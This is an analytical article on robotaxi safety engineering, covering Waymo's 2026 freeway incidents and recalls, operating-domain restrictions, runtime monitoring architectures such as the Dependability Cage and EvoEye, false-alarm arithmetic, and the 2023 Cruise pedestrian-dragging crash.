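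Eleven Waymo cars have entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). On 6 November Waymo changed its operating limits to reduce the cars' exposure to closures, but three days later three cars drove into lanes that crews had coned off. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

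On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", partly because three cars had entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) dates this to 5 November, so it is unclear whether it is the same incident as the one on 9 November. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on US 101. It has since stopped driverless freeway trips in all its other markets and recalled about 4,500 vehicles over their handling of closed lanes. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that a second recall, filed at the same time, concerns manual traffic control.

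Eleven entries in 40 days is close to the 13 that Waymo recorded over 38 days in spring, but the comparison doesn't show whether the June software was any better. The fleet may have driven far more freeway miles in autumn, or fewer, and one badly marked closure can cause half the entries in a single night. The DMV didn't need a rate to act, because cars were still driving at workers after Waymo had said it had dealt with the problem.

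### Shrinking the operational design domain

Waymo first responded to the flood and the freeway problems by narrowing the conditions in which its cars may drive. This is the quickest way to adapt a fleet because the company doesn't have to improve the cars' driving. It changes the map, or the rules for when and where cars may go, and the new limits apply to every car within hours. The flood limits were in force on the day of the accident. New software for construction zones took four weeks to begin reaching the cars and six to reach all of them, and it did not solve the problem.

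A restriction also leaves the driving software alone, so the miles behind it still count for the roads and weather that remain.

The pause affects service in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, where it had opened freeways, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Trips there now take different and often longer routes, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* predicts that Waymo's prices will compare less favorably with Uber's and Lyft's. Waymo also loses evidence, because its fleet collects no driverless freeway miles during the pause. It is continuing freeway tests with specialists at the wheel, but those miles have the same weakness as Tesla's supervised ones.

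How well a restriction works depends on whether a person or software can recognise the condition in time. Waymo has tried several kinds of restriction.

| Restriction | What Waymo has to know | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No driverless freeway trips at all (May and November 2026) | Which roads are freeways | Cars cannot enter closed freeway lanes, and customers lose the faster routes |
| Less exposure to freeway closures (6 November) | Where and when crews close lanes | Three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November |
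| No driving where faster roads are likely to flood (20 April) | Where and when roads will flood | A car got stranded in Atlanta in May |
| No service during a forecast storm (23 November) | The weather forecast | Bay Area customers had no rides at the start of Thanksgiving week |

Crude restrictions are more dependable than narrow ones. A map shows reliably whether a road is a freeway, but much less reliably whether a crew has closed the second lane tonight, since crews start early, finish late and move their cones. A narrow restriction keeps more of the service running, but it fails whenever that information is missing or out of date. The car must then rely on the same perception and judgement that made the restriction necessary.

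Storms suit this approach because they are usually forecast. Before the storms of late November, San Francisco's mayor and Waymo spent several days discussing the forecast, and the company stopped its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). It planned to return gradually as the weather improved. The week before, it had kept part of its fleet running in the rain, and five cars got stuck.

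Advance notice is not always enough. The organisers of the city's 2026 Fourth of July fireworks had set up a geofence, a boundary on the map meant to manage the traffic, but several driverless cars still stalled in the crowds. Tow trucks could not get through the jam, and some removals took three to four hours, as CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports. Lurie then wrote to the state, asking it to require tests showing that the cars can cope with large events.

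Waymo's domain has also expanded. On 14 August 2026, two weeks after the return to Phoenix's freeways, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for a larger part of California and for its Ojai taxis. Because the domain grew and shrank several times in a year, a failure rate for the whole of 2026 would average over different sets of roads and weather.

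The power cut on 20 December came without warning, so Waymo could withdraw its cars only after they were already in the dark streets, and they had to leave through the same junctions that were holding them up. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that emergency officials can now declare an area off limits, and that driverless cars already inside it must leave. A car queued for remote assistance cannot comply until somebody answers, unless its own software can find a safe way out.

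## The Dependability Cage: a car that reconfigures itself while driving

Waymo needed only hours to keep its whole fleet away from flooded roads, but a car travelling at 40 km/h covers 11 metres every second, so it has to adapt to the unexpected with the hardware and software it already has. It can ignore a sensor, switch to simpler software, slow down or stop. This helps only if the car makes the right change in time. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi made the wrong one and dragged a woman along a San Francisco street.

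### A loop and a simpler substitute

Engineers often describe a self-adapting system as a loop of four steps. The system monitors itself and its surroundings, analyses the readings for signs of trouble, plans a change and executes it. All four steps use shared knowledge, such as the limits of each sensor and the changes the designers permit. The loop is called MAPE-K, after the initials of the four steps and of "knowledge". IBM researchers proposed it in the early 2000s for computer systems that manage themselves.

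Suppose ice forms on a camera. The monitoring step measures falling contrast in the images. The analysis step compares the contrast with stored test results and finds that the camera can no longer detect pedestrians more than 20 metres away. The planning step chooses a lower top speed, and the execution step sends that limit to the software that controls the car. The loop then repeats with new readings. The car has degraded gracefully, meaning it continues with fewer or simpler functions instead of failing altogether.

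A car that works out its own changes on the road may make one that nobody has tested. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, avoids this by allowing only one change. As Tsai and Hariri (2026) explain in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, a high-performance controller drives the car, and a verified baseline controller takes over when something threatens safety. Engineers have to prove that the simple controller can rescue the car from every state in which a handover may happen, but they don't have to prove that the complex one is safe.

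Even with that proof, the simple controller can prevent a collision only if it takes over early enough. If it needs half a second to take over and then brakes at 6 m/s², a car at 40 km/h travels 5.6 metres before the brakes act and another 10.3 metres before it stops, so the switch has to begin while the obstacle is at least 16 metres away. If the switch began at 12 metres, the controller would behave as proved, but the car would still hit the obstacle.

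The simple controller also helps only with dangers that the switching rule covers. Tsai and Hariri simulated cars whose planner issued faulty commands, for example to skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste too much time for the trip to succeed. A car can do these things without coming close to a collision. They ran each design 108 times, and these four designs show the pattern.

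| Design | Missions completed | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 44% | 0 |
| Simplex, watching for collisions | 44% | 1.4 |
| Monitor that checks the mission's rules at the current moment | 44% | 30 |
| Monitor that predicts several steps ahead | 73% | 5.4 |

Simplex detected none of the mission faults. The monitor that checked only the current moment detected many, but often too late to save the mission, so its 30 interventions per run achieved nothing. These percentages come from a simple motorway simulator with faults that Tsai and Hariri designed, and they won't carry over to real roads. But real cars have had this type of fault, such as Waymo's, which could enter closed freeway lanes while keeping a safe distance from everything around them.

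### Inside the cage

Mobileye's driving rules can keep a car from causing a crash only if its perception is right. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) presents a design from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany that concentrates on this weakness. It monitors the perception software and gives the car a fallback.

Several learned perception models run in parallel, ideally on different sensors. Each produces a list of objects with their class, position and orientation. A component called the voter drops any model whose list deviates too far from the others, and fusion software merges the remaining lists.

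The Function Monitor determines when a model has deviated too far. It compares only objects inside a Safe Zone, because a lidar generally detects objects further away and over a wider area than a camera, so their full lists of objects would never match. The zone is an area around the car that depends on its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. At a braking rate of 4 m/s², the braking distance alone is 9 metres from 30 km/h and 24 metres from 50 km/h. The monitor compares each object's class, distance and dimensions, with tolerances that developers take from their hazard analysis. If the lists differ by more than these tolerances, it raises a flag, and the car reconfigures the voter.

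This saves computing power and avoids needless alarms, but it also delays real ones. Two models may disagree about an object for several seconds before it enters the zone, and by then an emergency stop may be the only response left.

The design passes an object to the fusion software only if a majority of the models confirm it. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) lists this rule among several ways of combining sources. The choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose each of three models misses a real pedestrian 1% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 1% of the time, and their errors are independent.

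| Rule | Real pedestrian missed | Nonexistent pedestrian reported |
|---|---|---|
| One model is enough | 1 in a million | 3% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 3% | 1 in a million |

Majority voting reduces both errors about thirtyfold. The benefit shrinks if the models share weaknesses, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. If a tenth of each model's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a gap in their training data, majority voting misses 0.12% of pedestrians, four times as many as when the models' errors are independent.

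Unfamiliar objects are the most likely to expose a gap that the models share. If two models classify the road as empty and one correctly detects an overturned trailer, the voter excludes the correct model. The Function Monitor would still raise a flag and record the scene, but the car would be relying on the wrong result.

The Anomaly Monitor is meant for such cases. It checks whether the sensor input resembles the models' training data, rather than comparing the models with each other. One technique is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Because it was trained only on familiar scenes, it rebuilds those well and unfamiliar things badly. The anomaly score is the difference between the image and its reconstruction, and a high score marks the input as anomalous. Familiar things can also raise the score when they behave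 oddly, as in Aslam and colleagues' example of a cyclist doing a wheelie. Cheng and colleagues describe another technique, which stores the patterns of active and inactive neurons that training images produce and rejects any decision that comes with a new pattern.

When the Anomaly Monitor flags a problem, a switch replaces the learned models with a non-learned fallback. The fallback groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and uses fixed size limits to fit a simple shape to each, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. Engineers can read and check these rules, so the fallback serves the same role as the verified controller in Simplex.

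Either flag also starts a recording. The sensors in the Clausthal project produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre, so a taxi that drives 300 km a day would collect about 10 terabytes. A clip covering 250 metres is only 8 gigabytes, and developers can use it to retrain the models, much as Tesla does with the clips its triggers save.

The car refers problems it can't solve to a remote control centre. An operator there sees the lidar and camera data and can change the driving mode, stop the car, steer it remotely or send someone to it. The car gets responsibility back only when the operator confirms that the problem is over.

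### A sofa in the lane

A sofa has fallen off a van and lies in the road, 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. None of the car's three perception models has processed an image of a sofa in traffic before. Two classify the sofa as a small parked car, and the third detects an obstacle but assigns it no class.

The sofa is still outside the Safe Zone, so the Function Monitor ignores the disagreement. The Anomaly Monitor checks the whole camera image. If its score crosses the threshold at 45 metres, the car switches to the lidar fallback and starts recording. The fallback finds a cluster of points two metres long and less than a metre high, too small for a car and the wrong shape for a standing person. Aslam and colleagues describe shapes for vehicles and pedestrians but give no rule for clusters that fit neither. A careful designer would treat every such cluster as an obstacle, so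 the car would slow and stop, and an operator would decide how it gets past.

If the Anomaly Monitor misses the sofa, the car drives on until the sofa enters the Safe Zone. The Function Monitor then finds that two models identify the sofa as a parked car and the third does not, so the voter discards the third model's output and the fused picture shows a parked car. This is wrong but safe, because the car will brake, though it might then wait behind the sofa indefinitely. If two models had detected an empty road instead, the majority rule would have removed the sofa from the fused picture.

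The car adapts to the sofa within seconds by using less of its software. Weeks later, after engineers have labelled the recording and retrained the models, the whole fleet can recognize sofas.

### Two scenes in a car park

Aslam and colleagues report results from two staged scenes in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, though they describe their validation as "extensive vehicle testing". Their car was a Volkswagen ID.3 with three lidars and four cameras in a roof box. The tests used the front lidar, one ordinary camera, a depth camera and a satellite positioning sensor, with one perception model for the camera and another for the lidar.

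To test the Function Monitor, the researchers stuck a poster of a car on a box and put it in the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model found only a few scattered points and did not classify them. When the poster entered the Safe Zone, the monitor raised a flag and the car made an emergency stop. With only two models, neither can be outvoted, so this test could not show the voter excluding a faulty model while the car drove on with the rest.

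To test the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The models had been trained on pedestrians, but not on any lying down. The monitor flagged the scene, the car stopped, and the system recorded the data. The team retrained the perception model on the recording and repeated the scene. This time the model recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor neither flagged the scene nor triggered an emergency stop.

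That is the intended result, but after retraining, the car's ordinary planning software has to brake for the person, and Aslam and colleagues don't report whether it did. They also tested the retrained model on the same kind of scene they had just trained it on, so the test can't show whether it would recognise someone lying in a different position on a wet street at night. They didn't check whether the model still recognised everything it had recognised before retraining. EvoEye, a monitor that retrains on its own errors, has the same risk.

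Aslam and colleagues call their evaluation qualitative. They give no speeds, braking distances, reaction times or number of repetitions, and no rates of missed objects or false alarms. The tests show that both monitors can trigger an emergency stop in a real car. However, the team tested each monitor separately, without the logic that combines them. They also did not test the switch to the lidar fallback, so they have not shown that the car can keep driving after a failure, which is the purpose of the design. They plan to measure the combined monitoring and the ability to keep driving on public roads.

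RAND's formula for a test without failures also applies to monitors. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one unfamiliar object in 100, testers need it to detect 299 in a row, and those objects must fairly represent what the car will meet. Choosing the objects may be harder than running the tests, since testers can only use objects that somebody has thought of.

False alarms may matter just as much. If the Anomaly Monitor checked ten images a second and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, each car would have a false alarm every 2.8 hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars would have 18 a minute, nearly half of what the remote team in the blackout example could handle.

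### Designs that rearrange more of the car

Comparing the cage with its rivals is difficult because each design addresses its own problem at its own level of abstraction, and combining the designs into one architecture is even harder. Sorokos, Wolf and colleagues (2024) found this in *Evaluating Self-Adaptive Architectures for Automated Driving Systems*, where they derived criteria from standards and earlier research and applied them to several designs, using a Level 3 system for motorways as the common case.

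The cage changes which results the car uses. *Context-Aware and Resilient System Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Kain, Mundhenk and colleagues, most of them at Volkswagen, 2025) describes a design that also changes which programs run, on which of the car's computers, and with how many backup copies. Its three layers form something close to a complete MAPE-K loop. The context layer works out the car's circumstances from sensors, online services and the passenger's wishes, and turns them into requirements. The reconfiguration layer finds an arrangement of programs that meets the requirements. The architecture layer installs it after a safety check and monitors the health of the computers and programs. If something breaks, the reconfiguration layer looks for a new arrangement, and if safety falls below a set level, the car makes an emergency stop.

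In one example, a taxi in a city runs its pedestrian detector with two backup copies. On a snowy motorway, where people on foot are unlikely, it needs only one backup and can use the computing power for other programs. This is efficient on average, but it reduces the protection against pedestrians where they are least expected. Motorways do sometimes have people on foot, such as the road crews whose closed freeway lanes Waymo's cars entered in 2026.

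Kain and colleagues planned a simulator but had not yet built one. Their design also allows many ways to assign programs to computers. With 20 programs and 4 computers, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion. Rules about memory and backups exclude most of these, but the rest could still be far too many to test.

Any such design has to measure how well the car is performing. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, distinguish a degradation, which reduces performance, from a failure, in which a function is lost. A reduced ability to recognise pedestrians is much harder to detect than a dead camera, because a car can't count the pedestrians it misses. Engineers have to use indirect measures, such as disagreement between several models, or conditions known to affect perception, like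 darkness, rain and speed. Schubert and colleagues report that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has built a "robot monitor" that assesses the health of the whole vehicle, and that Waymo applies comparable principles. Neither company has published how it chooses what to measure.

### When to switch, and when to switch back

A car that reconfigures itself also needs a rule for changing back. Suppose the car uses the fallback whenever the anomaly score is above 0.5, and the true score on a street is exactly 0.5. Each reading contains a little noise, so about half fall on each side. With ten independent readings a second, the car would switch perception software about five times a second. Detected objects would jump or vanish with the switches, and the planning software might brake and accelerate in response.

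The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a different threshold for each direction, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. If the car switches to the fallback above 0.6 and back below 0.4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, only 2.3% of readings are far enough from 0.5 to cause a switch, so the car switches about once every 4.4 seconds. With thresholds of 0.65 and 0.35, it switches about once every 74 seconds. These figures would differ in practice because successive camera images are nearly identical, so real readings are not independent, but a wider gap always means fewer switches. It also delays the response or prevents it. A score that rises to 0.62 and stays there would trigger the fallback under the narrower gap but never under the wider one.

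Designers can also set a minimum dwell time, a period for which the car must keep its new configuration. Control theorists have shown why this matters. Two controllers can each be stable, in the sense that each steadily reduces the car's deviation from its path, and rapid switching between them can still make the deviation grow. Let V measure the deviation. Under either controller it shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), but each switch may multiply it by up to μ, because the new controller has different settings. After one switch and a stay of τ seconds, V has changed by a factor of at most

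μ × e^(−λτ)

This is less than 1 only if

τ > ln(μ) / λ

If each switch can triple the deviation, and λ is 0.5 per second, the car must keep each configuration for more than 2.2 seconds.

Applying that rule in both directions would be dangerous, because a car that had just returned to its learned models would have to wait 2.2 seconds, or 24 metres at 40 km/h, before it could react to a person in the road. The switch to the safer configuration should be immediate, and only the return should be slow. The cage's remote operators could provide that delay, since the car gets responsibility back only after one of them confirms the return.

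Limiting the number of configurations makes testing feasible. With three perception models, the cage's voter can use all three or any two of them, which makes four configurations. The lidar fallback and a stop bring the total to six, with 30 possible switches from one to another, and developers could test every one. A car restricted in this way may lack the best response to a strange situation, but engineers know in advance every configuration it can adopt.

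The fallback is still difficult to test properly because the car seldom uses it. If the fallback drives one mile in a thousand, the fleet has to cover 1.6 billion miles before the fallback has driven the 1.6 million miles without a reported crash that RAND's formula requires. Developers can collect those miles sooner by turning the fallback on deliberately, but most would be ordinary miles, without the strange scenes that trigger it in service.

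The fallback also detects less than the software it replaces. Lidar points grouped into shapes can't show whether a traffic light is red or a brake light is on, so the fallback can guide a car to the roadside but not through a busy city. Its range also limits the car's safe speed. If it reliably detects obstacles up to 20 metres away, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², the car can stop in time only from 39 km/h or less. A car that switches to the fallback at 50 km/h needs 31 metres, so the safety procedure itself leaves the car driving too fast for its detection range until it slows down.

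### Twenty feet in San Francisco

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the empty robotaxi run by General Motors' Cruise was waiting at a red light next to a human-driven Nissan. Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by a law firm, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and paid for both. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
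|---|---|
| −7.9 s | A pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead, against the signal. The robotaxi keeps accelerating. |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan, in the next lane, hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer away. |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop with her underneath. |
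| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 s | A wheel-speed mismatch triggers a stop. |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 metres) from its first stop. |

Cruise's cars were designed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a serious frontal collision, but to clear the traffic lane after a lesser one. The software inferred the point of impact from the last known positions of nearby objects. The woman was so low and close that the lidars detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, classified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over to the outermost lane.

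The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Under ISO 21448, this was a functional insufficiency. In MAPE-K terms, the analysis step went wrong, and the planning and execution steps then worked as designed. Pulling over was a standard response that Cruise had prepared to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Such a response is safe only in the situation it was prepared for, and the car had misidentified the situation.

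A much cruder monitor ended the dragging. The woman's body was holding back one of the wheels, and the car's software detected that the wheel was turning at a different rate from the others. Cruise had defined five degraded states, ranging from a harmless defect that could wait until the end of the shift to a complete loss of automated driving that required a quick stop in the lane. This mismatch put the car into one of these states, and it stopped. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel check didn't need a correct picture of the scene, which supports using simple safeguards that don't depend on the main software.

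Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it moved again. Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman thinks a brief wait for them would have been justified. Requiring the car to stay still for at least ten seconds after any collision would have provided that wait without better perception. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to move quickly because the city had criticised it for stalled robotaxis that blocked traffic, the same complaint Waymo faced after the blackout.

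The two analyses differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. According to Exponent's summary, this may not have been possible even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and reasonable human drivers would probably have hit her too. Koopman cites calculations in the same report to argue that braking immediately when she landed in the lane would have prevented the impact. Simple arithmetic narrowly supports Koopman. A car doing 18.4 mph that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 4.2 metres. She was 6.6 metres away, so the robotaxi had 0.28 seconds to react, but it sent its braking command after 0.53 seconds.

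The remedy was a software update to the collision detection system. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that a car with the update would have remained stationary after the 2 October crash. The recall covered 950 units, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023). Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in its driverless cars before they returned to the road.

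After three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles. At that rate, the chance of such a collision in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the defect. At Waymo's present mileage, a defect this rare would cause one to ten such collisions in half a year.

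California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging, and Cruise stopped all driverless operations two days later. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff.

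Supervised driving had resumed on a small scale when GM (2024) announced in *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* that it would stop funding the robotaxi. Engadget's *Cruise lays off half its staff after GM sunsets robotaxi program* reports that about half of the remaining employees lost their jobs and that some of the others moved to Super Cruise, GM's hands-free driver assistance system. The driverless taxis never returned, so the corrected collision software logged no driverless miles. But Popa (2026) reports in *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis* that GM's chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, expects the company's work on self-driving personal cars to lead back to robotaxis eventually.

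## EvoEye: a monitor that learns from its own mistakes

The Clausthal researchers retrained their car's perception on a scene that the Anomaly Monitor had flagged. That only works for scenes the monitor catches. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes software that searches a simulator for situations in which its own monitor makes errors, then retrains the monitor on them.

### One risk score from four modules

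EvoEye's monitor, FusionMonitor, reads the messages that the driving system's modules already send each other. The perception module supplies the detected obstacles, the prediction module their expected paths, the planning module the car's intended path, and the control module the steering, throttle and brake commands. A small neural network condenses each message into a short list of numbers. Another merges the four lists, and a third combines the results from the last five frames, which span a quarter of a second. The output is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the risk of a collision within the next 3 seconds.

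The four modules can fail together in ways that no single module's output reveals. Suppose perception loses a van for a moment. Prediction then has no path for it, and planning starts a lane change into what looks like a gap. Each message is plausible by itself, but it is implausible for a van to vanish just before a lane change. The whole network has only about 25,000 adjustable numbers and takes 2.5 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, so it could easily run in a car.

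### The update loop

The second component, BlindSpotEvolver, improves the monitor in rounds. Let Gᵣ be the monitor after round r, and Dᵣ all the simulated drives recorded so far. Every frame of a drive has a risk score ŷ from the monitor and a correct answer y, which is 1 in the last 3 seconds before a collision and 0 otherwise. The monitor's error on a drive x is

f(x) = average of |ŷ − y| over all frames of x

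To create a new drive, the software picks an old one at random and checks the errors on similar drives. If these are large, or differ a lot from one drive to the next, it will probably vary the old drive slightly. Otherwise it tends to draw a fresh one from anywhere in the scenario space. After 20 new drives, D′ᵣ, it retrains the monitor:

Dᵣ₊₁ = Dᵣ ∪ D′ᵣ
Gᵣ₊₁ = Update(Gᵣ, Dᵣ₊₁)

It then recalculates every error with the new monitor and starts the next round. An ordinary search for crashes would keep returning to those the monitor already predicts, but this one moves on from them. It also collects near misses that the monitor mistook for crashes.

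Because the error is averaged over all frames, the search penalizes a slightly raised score throughout a harmless drive more than a completely missed crash. A highway drive in the experiment has about 400 frames, of which at most 60 precede a crash. A monitor that scores 0 throughout a drive that ends in a crash therefore gets an error of at most about 0.15, while one that scores 0.2 throughout a harmless drive gets 0.2.

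### Two scenarios in a simulator

Cheng, Briand and Xie tested EvoEye on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in the CARLA driving simulator. Apollo had to process simulated sensor data, so its perception could make mistakes. In one scenario, Apollo drives on a highway while six other vehicles overtake, cut in and brake. In the other, it crosses an urban junction while five vehicles turn or cross in front of it. Apollo crashed in 25 of the 75 highway test drives and in 99 of the 132 junction test drives.

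Recall is the share of unsafe frames that a monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of safe frames that it flags by mistake. A monitor can get perfect recall by flagging everything, so the researchers set each monitor's threshold on separate drives to give a false-positive rate of about 5%, and then compared recall. They also report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

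F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The evaluation compared EvoEye with two rule-based monitors and an autoencoder. One rule flags a short time to collision, and the other applies Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formulas. The autoencoder detects anomalies, following the approach of *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

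| Monitor, threshold set for 5% false positives | Highway recall | Highway F1 | Junction recall | Junction F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 0 | 35.0% | 41.6 |
| RSS | 0% | 0 | 2.0% | 3.7 |
| Autoencoder | 11.1% | 7.5 | 23.4% | 27.2 |
| EvoEye before its update loop | 48.9% | 30.1 | 64.8% | 67.8 |
| EvoEye after its update loop | 56.4% | 34.4 | 75.0% | 71.5 |

EvoEye's largest advantage, 37.8 percentage points of recall on the highway (48.9% against 11.1%), comes from FusionMonitor's design, since the monitor had not yet learned from any of its mistakes. The learning loop added another 7.5 points on the highway and 10.2 at the junction. Some of the junction gain came from the monitor flagging frames more readily, since the published precision implies that the share of safe frames flagged rose from about 4.8% to 6.2%. But the chance that a random unsafe frame scores higher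 than a random safe one, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also rose from 91.8% to 94.3%.

The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the crash on the highway and 2.8 seconds before it at the junction, where the time-to-collision rule gave only 1.1 seconds of warning. Because the monitor is trained to predict crashes up to 3 seconds ahead, its first warning in at least half of the highway crashes came on a frame that counts as safe. It is hard to tell whether such a warning was early or a false alarm that happened to precede a crash.

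To test the loop, the researchers ran EvoEye's search, random sampling, and AVFuzzer, which searches for crashes, for six hours of simulation each. They then compared the retrained monitors on a "hard set" built from the unsafe frames that the original monitor had missed. EvoEye beat the better of the other two by up to 13.2 F1 points, though its F1 was only 25.7 where its lead was largest. Only the comparison between the three methods is informative, because the original monitor scores zero on this set by construction and nearly any other monitor would beat it.

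### 1,800 false flags an hour

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. At a 5% false-positive rate, it would raise 1,800 false flags in an hour of safe driving. EvoEye works at 20 frames a second, so it would raise 3,600 at the same false-positive rate.

The precision a monitor reaches depends on how common danger is. With R for recall, F for the false-positive rate and b for the share of frames that are unsafe,

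precision = R × b / (R × b + F × (1 − b))

In the highway test, b was 3.8%, and about a quarter of EvoEye's flags were correct. Real streets are much safer. The human drivers in the insurance institute's benchmark had about four crashes per million miles, or one every 10,000 hours at 25 mph. At 10 frames a second, a monitor with EvoEye's highway recall would flag 17 of the 30 frames before each crash. Over the same 10,000 hours, it would raise 18 million false flags, so about one flag in a million would be correct.

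EvoEye's errors on successive frames are far from independent, so waiting for several flags in a row does not reliably filter out false ones. Judging by its scores, it raised at least one false flag in 42 of the 50 highway drives without a crash. Requiring three flags in a row, which adds only 0.2 seconds of delay, reduced that number to 39. If errors were independent, three consecutive false flags would occur about four times an hour and in only about six of the drives. At the junction, the same requirement reduced the number of crashes detected from 98 to 91 of 99.

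A wider filter helps more. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied hysteresis, which uses two thresholds, to a monitor for rules such as stopping for school buses. In 30 minutes of uneventful simulated driving, the share of frames with a false flag fell from 8.29% to 0.98%, which is still about 350 frames an hour. *TRIM* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from a longer memory. When required to catch 95% of errors, its object-detection monitor falsely flagged 82.6% of frames using one frame and 77.4% using eight.

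It makes more sense to count alarms than frames, since a passenger experiences ten flagged frames in a row as one event. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted alarms in recordings of real driving, looking for stretches where the car's planned path came within a metre of another road user. Their best monitor missed about half of these stretches, even with a false alarm every two minutes. They had only 50 minutes of test driving, too little to measure its performance at one false alarm an hour.

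Another approach is to add up the evidence over time and raise an alarm only when the total is very strong. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that limits the probability of a false alarm over a whole episode rather than in each frame. If the limit were 1% and each trip counted as one episode, at most about one trip in 100 would have a false alarm.

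Waiting for evidence uses up warning time. A car at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 23 metres to stop, so it must start reacting at least 1.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle. With a 2.8-second warning, it can wait 1.1 seconds for confirmation and still stop in time. Half of EvoEye's junction warnings came less than 2.8 seconds ahead. The time-to-collision rule gave a warning of 1.1 seconds, which is too late even without a wait.

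How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the car does about them. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated for robots that intervening was worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate was below 1.01% in one setting and 0.45% in another. Its monitor had a nominal rate of 5% and a real one of about 7%. An unnecessary emergency stop on a busy road is far worse than slowing down slightly, so a sensible designer would demand much stronger evidence before the stop.

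### What retraining can erase

A neural network keeps all its abilities in the same set of weights, and training on new examples changes those weights. If the new examples show only flooded roads, nothing in the training stops the network from getting worse at junctions. Researchers call this loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting. Making the network resist change protects what it has already learned but limits how much it can learn from new cases, a trade-off known as the stability–plasticity problem.

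EvoEye's one safeguard against forgetting is that it keeps the data from every old drive and retrains on all of it. Cheng, Briand and Xie report that average performance rose, but they don't count the cases that the monitor caught before the update and missed afterwards. Their figures allow an estimate if the hard set consists of the frames that the original monitor missed in the highway test. The updated monitor's recall on that set then gives the number of newly caught frames, and subtracting the net increase in caught frames across the whole test gives the number lost.

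| Of 1,242 unsafe highway frames | Random sampling | Crash search | EvoEye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly caught after retraining | 86 | 82 | 198 |
| Caught before, missed after | 164 | 194 | 105 |
| Net change | −78 | −112 | +93 |

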